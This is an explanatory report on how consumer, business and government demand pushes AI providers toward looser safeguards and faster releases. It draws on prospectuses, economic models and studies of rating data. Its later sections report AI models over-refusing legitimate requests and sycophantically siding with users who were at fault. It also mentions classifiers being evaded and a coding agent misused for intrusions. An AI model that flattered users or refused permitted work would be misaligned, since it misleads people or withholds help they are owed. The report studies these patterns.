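# How customer demand pushes AI providers toward fewer restrictions and faster releases

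## Who buys AI models, and where their restrictions are set

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. No provider offers one without safeguards, which limit what a model does or who may use it. Providers train the model to decline some requests, write rules for customers, watch for abuse and test new models before release. These safeguards take time and money, and they sometimes hinder people doing harmless work. Those people can switch to a provider with looser rules or a newer model, so customer demand has some influence over how strict a model is and how soon it comes out. How much influence depends on who the buyer is and which safeguard the buyer wants changed.

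### The buyers

Consumers are the largest group by headcount. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 910 million weekly users across its products in the spring of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (2026). Many of them pay nothing. A consumer can cancel a subscription, rate an answer badly or complain in public, but one person's choice has no noticeable effect on the provider's revenue. Consumers influence providers when many of them do the same thing at about the same time.

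Businesses buy access to AI models for their staff or put a model inside their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of its first public share sale. More than 11,900 business customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The five largest supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. Customers of that size can expect to get a meeting with Anthropic if they ask, and the company told investors that some large customers could cut or stop their spending.

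Developers write software that sends requests to a model through an API, which lets one program use another. They overlap with businesses, since a bank's engineers are developers too, but they are treated separately here because they choose and configure the model. They also tend to pay by the amount they use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay per token (a small unit of text), according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Pay-per-use billing lets customers leave gradually. A developer can send half of an application's requests to a competing model and move them back a few days later without cancelling anything.

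Governments buy models for office work, and some buy them for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Unlike other customers, governments write the laws that providers must follow and can bar them from public contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI earned about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Enterprise Revenue Tops Consumer for the First Time* reports that by August OpenAI's chief financial officer had told investors that businesses had overtaken consumers. The article relays a CNBC report of a closed meeting, so the exact timing is uncertain, but it fits OpenAI's April forecast that the two would be equal by the end of the year. If the report is right, OpenAI now depends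 more than before on customers who can negotiate.

### Where a restriction can sit

A provider can put a restriction in at least seven places, and one ordinary request can be followed through all of them. The request comes from an early edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and in it a shopkeeper asks a model which shoplifting methods to look out for.

The provider first trains the model, using examples and written principles, to answer some requests and decline others. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution, and during training the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles in it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wants its model to give the shopkeeper a plain list of common theft methods, and it lists "I can't help with that" as a bad answer. It is also a bad answer to offer effective methods to someone who wants to steal.

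Who can change a trained behaviour depends on the kind of rule behind it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults. No customer can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Anthropic's constitution has similar constraints, including a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Defaults cover most behaviour and are the model's best guess at what people want when nobody has told it otherwise. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties but calls developers "operators".

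Customers can change a default immediately by typing an instruction, but changing the model's training takes longer. Staff from many departments at OpenAI approve changes to the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, and OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the text. A change prompted by customers' complaints may well take weeks or months to reach them, although OpenAI gives no figure.

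The usage policy is the provider's written rules on what customers may use a model for. If the shopkeeper is lying and uses the list to steal from a rival, OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person, not a fault in the model, and may act against the account. The provider alone writes the policy and can publish a new version in a day, but the policy only stops misuse when people and programs enforce it.

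Filters do some of that enforcement. These are programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check a request before the main model receives it or an answer before the user does. A crude filter might block the word "shoplifting", and with it the shopkeeper's question, even though the provider had trained the model to answer. Because a filter is separate from the model, engineers can adjust it without retraining anything, probably within days, and some providers let business customers adjust part of it themselves. Filters can also fail. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring systems, that these may become outdated, and that someone may disable them by accident.

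Account monitoring looks for patterns over many conversations. A provider can learn little from one question about shoplifting, but forty questions about a single chain's security tags, exits and staffing hours might lead it to suspend the account, which it can do the same day. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty targets, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring works less well when the provider does not know who its customer is. Anthropic acknowledges that its identity checks vary depending on how customers get access to its models, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to Financial Express, up from 11% in 2023.

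Permission prompts matter only for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as email or a web browser. The shopkeeper might have an agent search the till records for suspicious refunds and then write to neighbouring shops about the culprit. With a permission prompt, the agent stops and requests approval before it sends the message. Under OpenAI's guidance, its models should minimise irreversible actions but weigh that against finishing the job quickly. In many agent products, the user can switch off most prompts in the settings, which makes them the easiest restriction for a buyer to remove.

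Large customers can also negotiate contracts that add or loosen restrictions. A chain of four hundred shops might want a term that loosens the model's restrictions so it can play a convincing thief when training guards, and another that prohibits the provider from keeping the chain's camera footage. The negotiation can take months, and neither side can change a signed contract alone. Some government buyers have asked for a clause that allows any lawful use, whatever the usage policy says.

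Finally, release tests are the evaluations that a provider requires before it makes a model available. They check for dangers far more serious than shoplifting, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI covers risks from frontier capabilities, and the safeguards they require, in a separate document called the Preparedness Framework. The shopkeeper notices these tests only as a wait for the next model. Subject to any legal requirements, the provider decides what to test and what result is good enough, and these decisions take a good deal of judgement. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. A provider under pressure to release a model can shorten the testing or lower the standard for passing, and people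 outside the company may find it hard to tell.

Nearly everything known about these arrangements comes from the providers' own descriptions, and practice can differ from them. OpenAI, for example, says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A user who is refused usually cannot tell whether training or a filter caused it, so customers who complain that a model has become too strict can seldom identify what the provider should change.

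### Leaving, complaining and bargaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond when a firm's product gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit hurts the firm directly, but managers who see revenue fall have to guess why. Customers who complain tell managers what is wrong, but complaining takes more effort than leaving, and managers can ignore it if they believe the customer will stay anyway.

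Both exit and voice occur in the market for AI models. A developer who moves half of an application's requests to another provider is using exit, and the original provider will struggle to tell whether refusals, price or a competitor's better coding drove the decision. Consumers who post large numbers of complaints on a forum are using voice. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model of Hirschman's idea in which voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to the major US airlines. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so by that reasoning complaints should be common. The comparison with airlines is limited, however, because a developer can often switch models in an afternoon, whereas a traveller in a city that one airline dominates may have no other flight to take.

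Hirschman's categories of exit and voice don't easily cover conditional purchase, in which a buyer names a change and agrees to buy only if the provider makes it. Large buyers do this all the time. A retail chain that will sign only if the model can play a thief has told the provider which restriction to relax and how much the change is worth. The provider doesn't have to guess what the customer wants, as it would if the customer had simply left, and the money on offer makes the request harder to ignore than a complaint. The request also goes to people with the authority to agree, typically in sales and legal departments, and the result can be a private arrangement that other customers never hear about.

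Few buyers can make a purchase conditional on special terms. Anthropic's five largest customers each bring in about 5% of its revenue on average, and any of them could plausibly ask for such terms, as could a defence ministry. A consumer with a monthly subscription cannot, and most small developers must take the standard terms or go elsewhere. Buyers' conditions can also make a provider stricter. For example, a hospital may refuse to sign until the provider promises tighter handling of patient records.

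### Three meanings of "fewer restrictions"

Buyers and providers use "fewer restrictions" to mean three different changes, and evidence that customers want one doesn't show that they want the others.

Loosening restrictions can mean removing mistaken refusals. The shopkeeper asked a reasonable question, and declining it is an error that researchers call over-refusal. Correcting the error helps the shopkeeper and takes little protection from anyone. OpenAI acknowledges in the early Model Spec that a thief can use advice on deterring shoplifters as advice on shoplifting, but it accepts this because the alternative is to keep ordinary knowledge from everybody.

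It can also mean shifting a decision to the customer. Once the guards' trainer tells the model to play a thief, or the shopkeeper turns off the permission prompts, the customer judges what is appropriate. There is a good argument for this. As OpenAI points out, a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation, and the customer often knows both. OpenAI also does not want to rule on moral questions for all its users. But a customer who knows more about the job may have less reason to care about people outside it. If the shopkeeper's agent messages every shop in the street accusing the wrong person of theft, a stranger bears most of the harm from the shopkeeper's choice.

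The third meaning is giving up protection of other people. The provider drops a safeguard that protected someone other than itself or its customer, for instance by letting the model plan thefts for anyone who asks. Harm to such people is third-party harm. The other shopkeepers on the street, and on a far larger scale the potential victims of a bioweapon, may never have bought anything from the provider. They have no subscription to cancel and no contract to negotiate, so they cannot use exit or conditional purchase, and the provider does not risk losing their business if it ignores their complaints. The law may give them some standing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated public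 purpose. This duty does not specify how much weight each interest gets.

One adjustment can bring about more than one of these changes. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. Customers complain, and the provider raises the limit to 0.7. Requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7 now get through. Many will come from shopkeepers whom the filter had wrongly blocked, and some will come from thieves. The provider can truthfully say that it has reduced mistaken refusals, but it has also given up some protection of other people. To reduce mistaken refusals without losing that protection, it would need a filter that better separates shopkeepers from thieves, or some way to check who is asking, and either takes more work than raising the limit.

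## Which kinds of safety buyers pay for

The market can supply too little safety even though hardly any buyers want an AI model to cause an accident, because safeguards inconvenience the buyer but often mostly protect other people.

In an invented example, a safeguard makes a model refuse some requests and answer others more slowly, and the buyer would pay $10 a month to avoid this. The safeguard also prevents accidents, which saves the buyer an average of $4 a month and other people $20. With the safeguard, the buyer is $6 a month worse off, while society, including the buyer, is $14 better off ($4 plus $20, minus $10). A buyer who counts only their own gains and losses will prefer a model without it.

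If the safeguard saves the buyer $12 instead of $4, the buyer comes out $2 ahead and wants it. The $20 doesn't affect either decision. Even if it were $2,000, the buyer who saves $4 would still choose the model without the safeguard.

Economists call a harm or benefit to someone outside a transaction an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives the example of AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product.

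The arithmetic assumes buyers are selfish, but most people care at least a little about strangers. A buyer who counted each dollar of other people's losses as 30 cents would value the $20 saved for others at $6, add the $4 and break even. If the safeguard saved others only $10, the buyer would have to count each dollar as 60 cents to break even. So the size of the problem depends partly on how much buyers care about strangers.

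### How a small disadvantage moves market share

Economists often describe a choice between similar products with the logit formula. Each product has a utility, a number for how much it appeals to the average buyer, and individual tastes vary at random around that average. The market share of product i is then

share_i = exp(u_i) / sum of exp(u_j) over all products

where u_i is the product's utility and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two equally appealing models get half the market each. Suppose one provider adds a safeguard that costs buyers 0.5 units of utility. Its model now counts for exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, against 1 for the rival, and its share is 0.61 divided by 1.61, about 38%. With four providers instead of two, the stricter one would fall from 25% to about 17%.

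An experiment gives a rough dollar value for a unit of utility. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) had 1,999 American users of AI assistants choose between hypothetical plans. Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. At that rate, half a unit of utility is worth roughly $12 a month, and the $6 loss in the example would reduce the stricter of two otherwise equal providers from 50% of the market to about 44%.

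The 38% figure applies when prices are equal and customers have no loyalty and no cost of switching. If prices can differ, the stricter provider can win its customers back by charging about $12 a month less, but it then earns less from each customer, including those who would have stayed anyway.

The stricter provider loses less market share when some customers are loyal. If half of each provider's customers never reconsider their choice and the other half split 38 to 62, the stricter provider keeps about 44% of the market.

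Switching costs mostly delay a stricter provider's loss of customers. Leaving is more trouble for existing users because the assistant has accumulated their past conversations and preferences. New customers have no such history, so the provider loses business among them first. A manager who looked only at this quarter's revenue might therefore conclude that the safeguard had cost nothing.

The formula also assumes that each buyer picks one product, and many don't. In Zou's survey, about 43% of users relied on different assistants for different tasks. Slator's *Crowdin Survey Enterprise AI Use* describes a poll of 152 enterprise professionals in the United States and Canada, 47.4% of whom used several providers for AI translation. A customer with two providers can use the strict one for most work and send the other whatever the first refuses. The strict provider then loses little revenue,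 but its safeguard doesn't prevent much harm if the second provider fulfills those requests.

Finally, an average can hide a group that strongly objects to a restriction. Most users might never notice a filter on computer security questions, but it might drive away people who test networks for a living. If those people spend heavily, the provider will notice losing them long before it notices any change in its overall share.

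### Safety that buyers cannot check

Even the buyer who would gain $2 from the safeguard has to know that it works. Diners can judge a meal once they have eaten it, but a driver whose car runs well after a repair may still not know whether the garage needed to replace the part. Economists call something like the repair a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge its quality even after using it.

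Much of an AI model's safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using it. A company that has used a model for a year without leaking any data doesn't know whether the safeguards stopped an attack or nobody attempted one. If the model helped a criminal elsewhere, the company will probably never hear of it. But it notices immediately when the model refuses a request. Because buyers see most of a safeguard's drawbacks and little of what it prevents, they probably undervalue even the protection meant for them.

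*A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises the economist George Akerlof's argument about second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only an average price that reflects the risk of getting a lemon, and this can drive the good cars out of the market. The same could happen with AI. In an invented example, buyers would pay $30 a month for a safe model and $20 for an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart. If half the models are safe, a model of unknown safety is worth $25 to them. A provider whose safe model costs $27 a month to run loses money at that price, so it drops the safeguards or leaves the market, even though buyers would have paid $30 for a model they knew was safe.

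Sellers of good cars can offer some proof of quality, and AI providers can try to do the same with outside audits or labels. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user study that simulates a lemons market for AI systems. Even a simple badge can reduce the use of harmful systems if its low-accuracy label reliably identifies the lemons. But some lemons in the study were as accurate as the good systems on outside tests and worse in other respects, so a label based on those tests would miss them. Certifying that a system avoids rare, serious failures is even harder, because a tester may have to wait a long time to see one.

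Anthropic's warning to investors about capabilities it might miss suggests that providers have a version of the same problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that companies with inaccurate information about the safety of their own products will invest less in safety than consumers want.

About 60% of the users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although this is easy to find out. Those who did know used an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleted histories. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of information, but people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

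### What formal models predict

Competition can produce safety when accidents hurt the buyer enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. These could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies bear the resulting reputational damage and any penalties, while the provider bears none of this directly.

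The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, and then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much extra training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, so a firm adds data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. This gives every firm a target, K, and the firm makes up whatever part of it the provider has not supplied:

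firm's own training = max(0, K − P), where K = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

P is the provider's training, measured by its usefulness to the firm. λ is the cost of a unit of the firm's own data, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. A measures how strongly a firm's profit responds to its costs, and β measures how quickly extra data prevents accidents. If β and λ are both 1 and b times A is 100, the firm's target for total training is 10. If the provider supplies 4, the firm adds 6. If the provider raises its contribution to 7, the firm cuts its own to 3, and the chatbot is no safer. The total rises only once the provider supplies more than 10.

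Competition raises each firm's target above what the firms would choose together. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it has no reason to count their loss against its own gain. In Tsoy's equations, if five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β is again 1, each firm's target is almost twice the level that would maximise their joint profit. Tsoy also finds that adding competitors can reduce total investment in safety, because each firm then has less profit to protect.

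The provider is more likely to invest too little in safety. It benefits from a safer model only through higher access fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The firms would jointly pay for more safety training, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests less when it charges by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, than when it charges a flat subscription.

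These results are encouraging only for accidents that cost the buyer money. The model counts harm to a stranger only if it leads to a penalty or a loss of reputation for the firm, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out even the harm to the firm's customers. Tsoy also assumes that further safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, which sets the $10 nuisance in the earlier example to zero. The travel agency resembles the buyer who saves $12, so its willingness to pay is weak evidence that buyers would pay for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people.

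Other economists have modelled competition in which a provider does have to give something up for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

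*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release too early or too late. They may rush to gain the advantage of being first, or hold back so that a rival discovers the dangers at its own expense. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), competing firms spend too much on AI capacity and too little on controlling it, and moving a little money from capacity to control would make society better off.

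All these models are meant to show how mechanisms would work under certain assumptions, not to measure actual customers. In the racing models, the pressure comes from the reward for arriving first. Customers add to that reward if they flock to whichever AI system comes out first, but the argument would also work if they had no objection to safeguards.

### What consumers say they would pay

The example implies that people will pay for safeguards that protect themselves, but much less for those that protect others. Experiments have tested the first prediction better than the second.

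Zou, who works at a company called Profound, recruited participants through an online panel in June 2026 and showed each of them six pairs of hypothetical plans. The plans differed in price and in what happened to the user's conversations, and participants could choose either plan or neither. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored content in answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the model's training. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that users did not consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, as one would expect of people protecting themselves. All three features protect the user, and Zou did not offer any that protect other people.

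Stated amounts like these can be too high, since nobody in the experiment had to pay. In March 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?* measured how much money American adults would want to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40. Zou's average for avoiding human review is about as large as that median for the whole service. The two studies measured different things, but it is hard to believe that a typical user would pay that much for one privacy term. Zou treats the figures as relative values, not market prices. People's reported behavior also suggests a lower number, since more than 80% were concerned about the use of their data but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

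Price matters a great deal in these choices and was the main reason for 38% of the decisions in Zou's experiment. *Demand for Conversational AI*, a separate experiment by Ash, Capozza and Galletta with 1,989 Americans, found that privacy affected demand, but that making a service free raised interest sharply. Commercial surveys suggest more willingness to pay. According to Bernama's *Usercentrics*, 52% of consumers in a 2026 survey said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with people's data, with an average premium of 7%. However, Usercentrics, a privacy software company, commissioned the survey, and respondents did not have to spend any money when they said yes.

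Trust seems to affect whether people will pay for AI more than it affects the amount they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents, people with greater trust in AI were more likely to name a monthly price above zero (an odds ratio of 1.52), but among those who named one, trust had no significant link with the amount. If safeguards increase trust, they might bring a provider more customers without allowing it to charge each one more. However, the study measured trust in AI generally, and people can trust a model because it is useful or because they recognise the brand.

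*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing protection of oneself with protection of others. In the study, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each participant made 11 choices between two systems that each displayed four of 11 ethical principles. Privacy was the most popular principle, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity, which mainly concern other people, came last. Applying the logit formula to the study's estimates, people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise equal system that offers solidarity 56% of the time. Choices between sustainability and solidarity would split almost exactly evenly.

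Participants gave more weight to avoiding harm when they imagined themselves as patients. When they imagined applying for a loan, avoiding harm mattered less and fairness became the most important principle. In each case they favoured protection against whatever might go wrong for them. But a fair system benefits other applicants too, so participants may have favoured fairness partly out of concern for others. The descriptions were short and abstract, and some participants may have passed over "solidarity" because they could not picture what a chatbot would do differently to provide it. Carroll and colleagues did not ask about safeguards against crimes or weapons.

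The averages here also hide large differences between people. The largest group that Carroll and colleagues identified, 47% of participants, slightly preferred responsibility but otherwise had almost no preference among the principles. The researchers suggest that these people may trust institutions to provide oversight. Bored participants would give similar answers, although everyone had passed an attention check at the start. At the other extreme, 8% cared intensely about avoiding harm. The formula predicts that this group would choose a system with that principle over one that offers solidarity 89% of the time. A careful provider could perhaps sustain a business on such customers, but they were most common among people who had imagined being patients, and they may mostly have wanted protection for themselves.

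A better experiment would make people spend money. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted. Participants talk to four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random, and anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it gets access at that cost. Participants do best to bid honestly, because they might miss a subscription they wanted if they bid too low or overpay if they bid too high. Researchers could offer two versions of the same model, one with a safeguard that protects only strangers, and compare the bids.

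People may want more safety as citizens than they will pay for as customers. In an experiment with 14,239 respondents, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal for governing AI if its objective was safety. The effect was slightly larger for AI in warfare, at 13.7 points, but varied widely between countries, from about 1 point to 22. Someone can support such a rule and still buy the least restricted model, because the rule would bind every provider, while a single customer who chooses a stricter model puts up with its restrictions and changes almost nothing. The respondents also didn't have to give anything up for their choices, so the experiment can't show how much usefulness they would sacrifice for safety.

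### What businesses look for

Businesses should want more safety than consumers do, because they bear more of the consequences when a model causes harm. A bank whose chatbot gives bad advice may face complaints, lawsuits and a regulator. In the example, part of the $20 in harm to other people becomes the bank's own expected loss. But this gives the bank a reason to prevent only harms that someone can trace to it, which excludes a criminal's misuse of the same model elsewhere.

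Surveys find that businesses care about protecting themselves. Futurum (2025) asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors. Expertise was a leading criterion for 52%, data handling and privacy for 51%, and price for 45%. The data date from November 2024, and the question covered suppliers of AI services generally, so the results may not describe how a developer picks a model today. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026*, based on a survey of 400 technical and business staff, describes governance, security and cost efficiency as decisive for AI projects. IBM sells products for all three and helped produce the survey. "Governance" might include concern for outsiders, but it can also mean little more than keeping records and controlling access.

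AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026) suggests a scoring scheme that gives no weight to harm to third parties. Capability gets 30% of the score, price 20%, and data terms and reliability 15% each. The last 20% is split equally between how the vendor retires old models and the options for running the model on the customer's own systems. A provider that halved the harm its model did to third parties would gain no points, and it would lose some if the safeguard reduced capability. This is one trade site's advice, and large companies may well use more careful criteria, but a purchasing department that followed it could not reward third-party safety even if its staff cared about it.

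Purchases are better evidence than stated criteria, but they rarely show why the buyer chose a product. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which reports a survey of chief information officers by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 78% of their companies were using OpenAI's models and 44% were using Anthropic's. Anthropic had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other leading provider. Demand for coding tools may explain at least part of that growth. In Zou's data on consumers, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of coding tasks, and a company that buys it for its programmers may never have compared its safeguards with those of other providers. Anthropic's growth is therefore uncertain evidence that buyers reward caution, even though the company presents itself as safety-focused. The same uncertainty applies to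 customers' response to its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and to providers' revenue during the safety pauses of 2026.

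## How user ratings count against refusals

A provider can see from a rating which answer a customer disliked, but has to guess why a customer left. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, and OpenAI also records which of two replies they prefer. People tend to mark refusals down. If a provider uses the ratings to train its next model, or to choose between versions of it, users can loosen the model's restrictions without complaining about them.

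### From a click to a new version

A common method of training starts with pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks for a rude joke about a neighbour, and the model writes the joke in one reply and declines in the other. The user picks the joke. From many thousands of such choices the provider trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

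This is the logit formula for market shares, applied to two answers instead of two products. If people pick the joke over the refusal nine times out of ten, the joke's score must be about 2.2 higher. The provider then has the main model answer new requests, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model learns a general pattern, the main model may also refuse less often on requests that nobody rated.

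A provider rewards more than user preference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, and explains that the relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.5 on user ratings and 0.7 on everything else, while a flattering answer scores 0.9 and 0.5. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62.

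Ratings also affect which version a provider releases. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same request and asks them to vote. The site uses the votes to compute a leaderboard, and some buyers consult it when they choose a model. OpenAI also runs a private test, in which it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it.

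### How Arena visitors vote on refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one request and two answers, to find out how voters treat refusals. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. The labels distinguish ethical refusals, in which the model declines because of safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, in which it can't do the task, for instance because it has no access to today's gold price.

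Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Voters chose models that expressed an ethical concern but still attempted the task much more often, 27% of the time against ordinary answers.

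Refusals lower a model's overall ranking less than they lower the score of a single answer, because most requests don't provoke one. If a tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer scores 51.5% on average and an ethical refusal 28.5%. A model that refused one request in ten would therefore average 49.2%. Only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals, a rate that would lower a model's average by about 0.6 points. Still, a provider choosing between two otherwise equal versions would have a reason to pick the one that refused less.

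Providers can also use AI models as judges, which cost less than human judges. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same comparisons to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both rated far fewer pairs as ties than people did, so wins per 100 losses are easier to compare between human and AI judges than win rates are.

| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
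|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Ethical refusal | 16 | 62 | 46 |
| Technical refusal | 35 | 45 | 37 |

The model judges were much more lenient than people towards ethical refusals but only slightly more lenient towards technical ones. Pasch attributes this to developers training the models to value cautious behaviour. A provider that replaces some human ratings with a model's judgments would therefore reduce, but not remove, the penalty for refusing.

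Arena visitors differ from typical customers because they choose to spend time comparing models, some of them probably to test the models' limits. Their votes don't show why they preferred an answer. It's also unclear whether a user who rates a refusal badly will leave the provider.

### Whether refused users leave

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at what people did after a refusal. Chatbots produce their answers partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it. Kireyev compared many near-identical requests in public logs covering 15 models. In one pair of conversations, two people asked Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech by a gangster. The person it refused stopped there, and the other carried on.

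Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made people between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, the largest of any model, 13.4 for a version from November 2023, 9.8 for one from January 2024, and close to zero for the later GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI may have made refusals less irritating, but the users may also have changed.

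Refusals can look worse than they are if a provider simply compares refused conversations with the rest. For the model Koala-13b, this comparison showed a loss of 21 points, which fell to 3 after Kireyev accounted for the content of the requests. People who send risky requests tend to stop early whether or not the model answers, so a manager who relied on the simple comparison would blame refusals for most of that early stopping.

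However, users who continue a conversation after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users who replied to a refusal, 78% repeated the request or pushed harder. The study also can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription, and the users in its logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers.

Some users who are refused probably take the request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a model of user choice to LMArena data. Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which helped weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. They estimate that making every provider follow the same refusal policy could concentrate the market further among proprietary providers.

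People may even prefer a wrong answer to an honest "I don't know." In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still slightly happier overall with an AI that never refused.

### Ratings for flattery

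A model can also earn good ratings by agreeing with people when it shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

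Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger.

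Participants nevertheless liked the flattering replies better. In the 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, they rated the quality of those replies 9% higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This was true even in the live chats, where participants had become less likely to apologize to someone they might have wronged, and that person doesn't rate the conversation.

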